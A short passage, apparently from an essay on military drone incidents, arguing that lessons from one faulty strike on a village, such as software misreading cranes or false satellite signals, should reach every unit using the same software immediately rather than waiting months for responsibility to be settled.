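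Military units also need the findings from one incident before the next launch, because other drones with the same software will probably make the same mistakes about cranes and false satellite signals. Investigators may need months to decide who was responsible for the strike on the village, but they could warn every unit using that software on the day they read the log.
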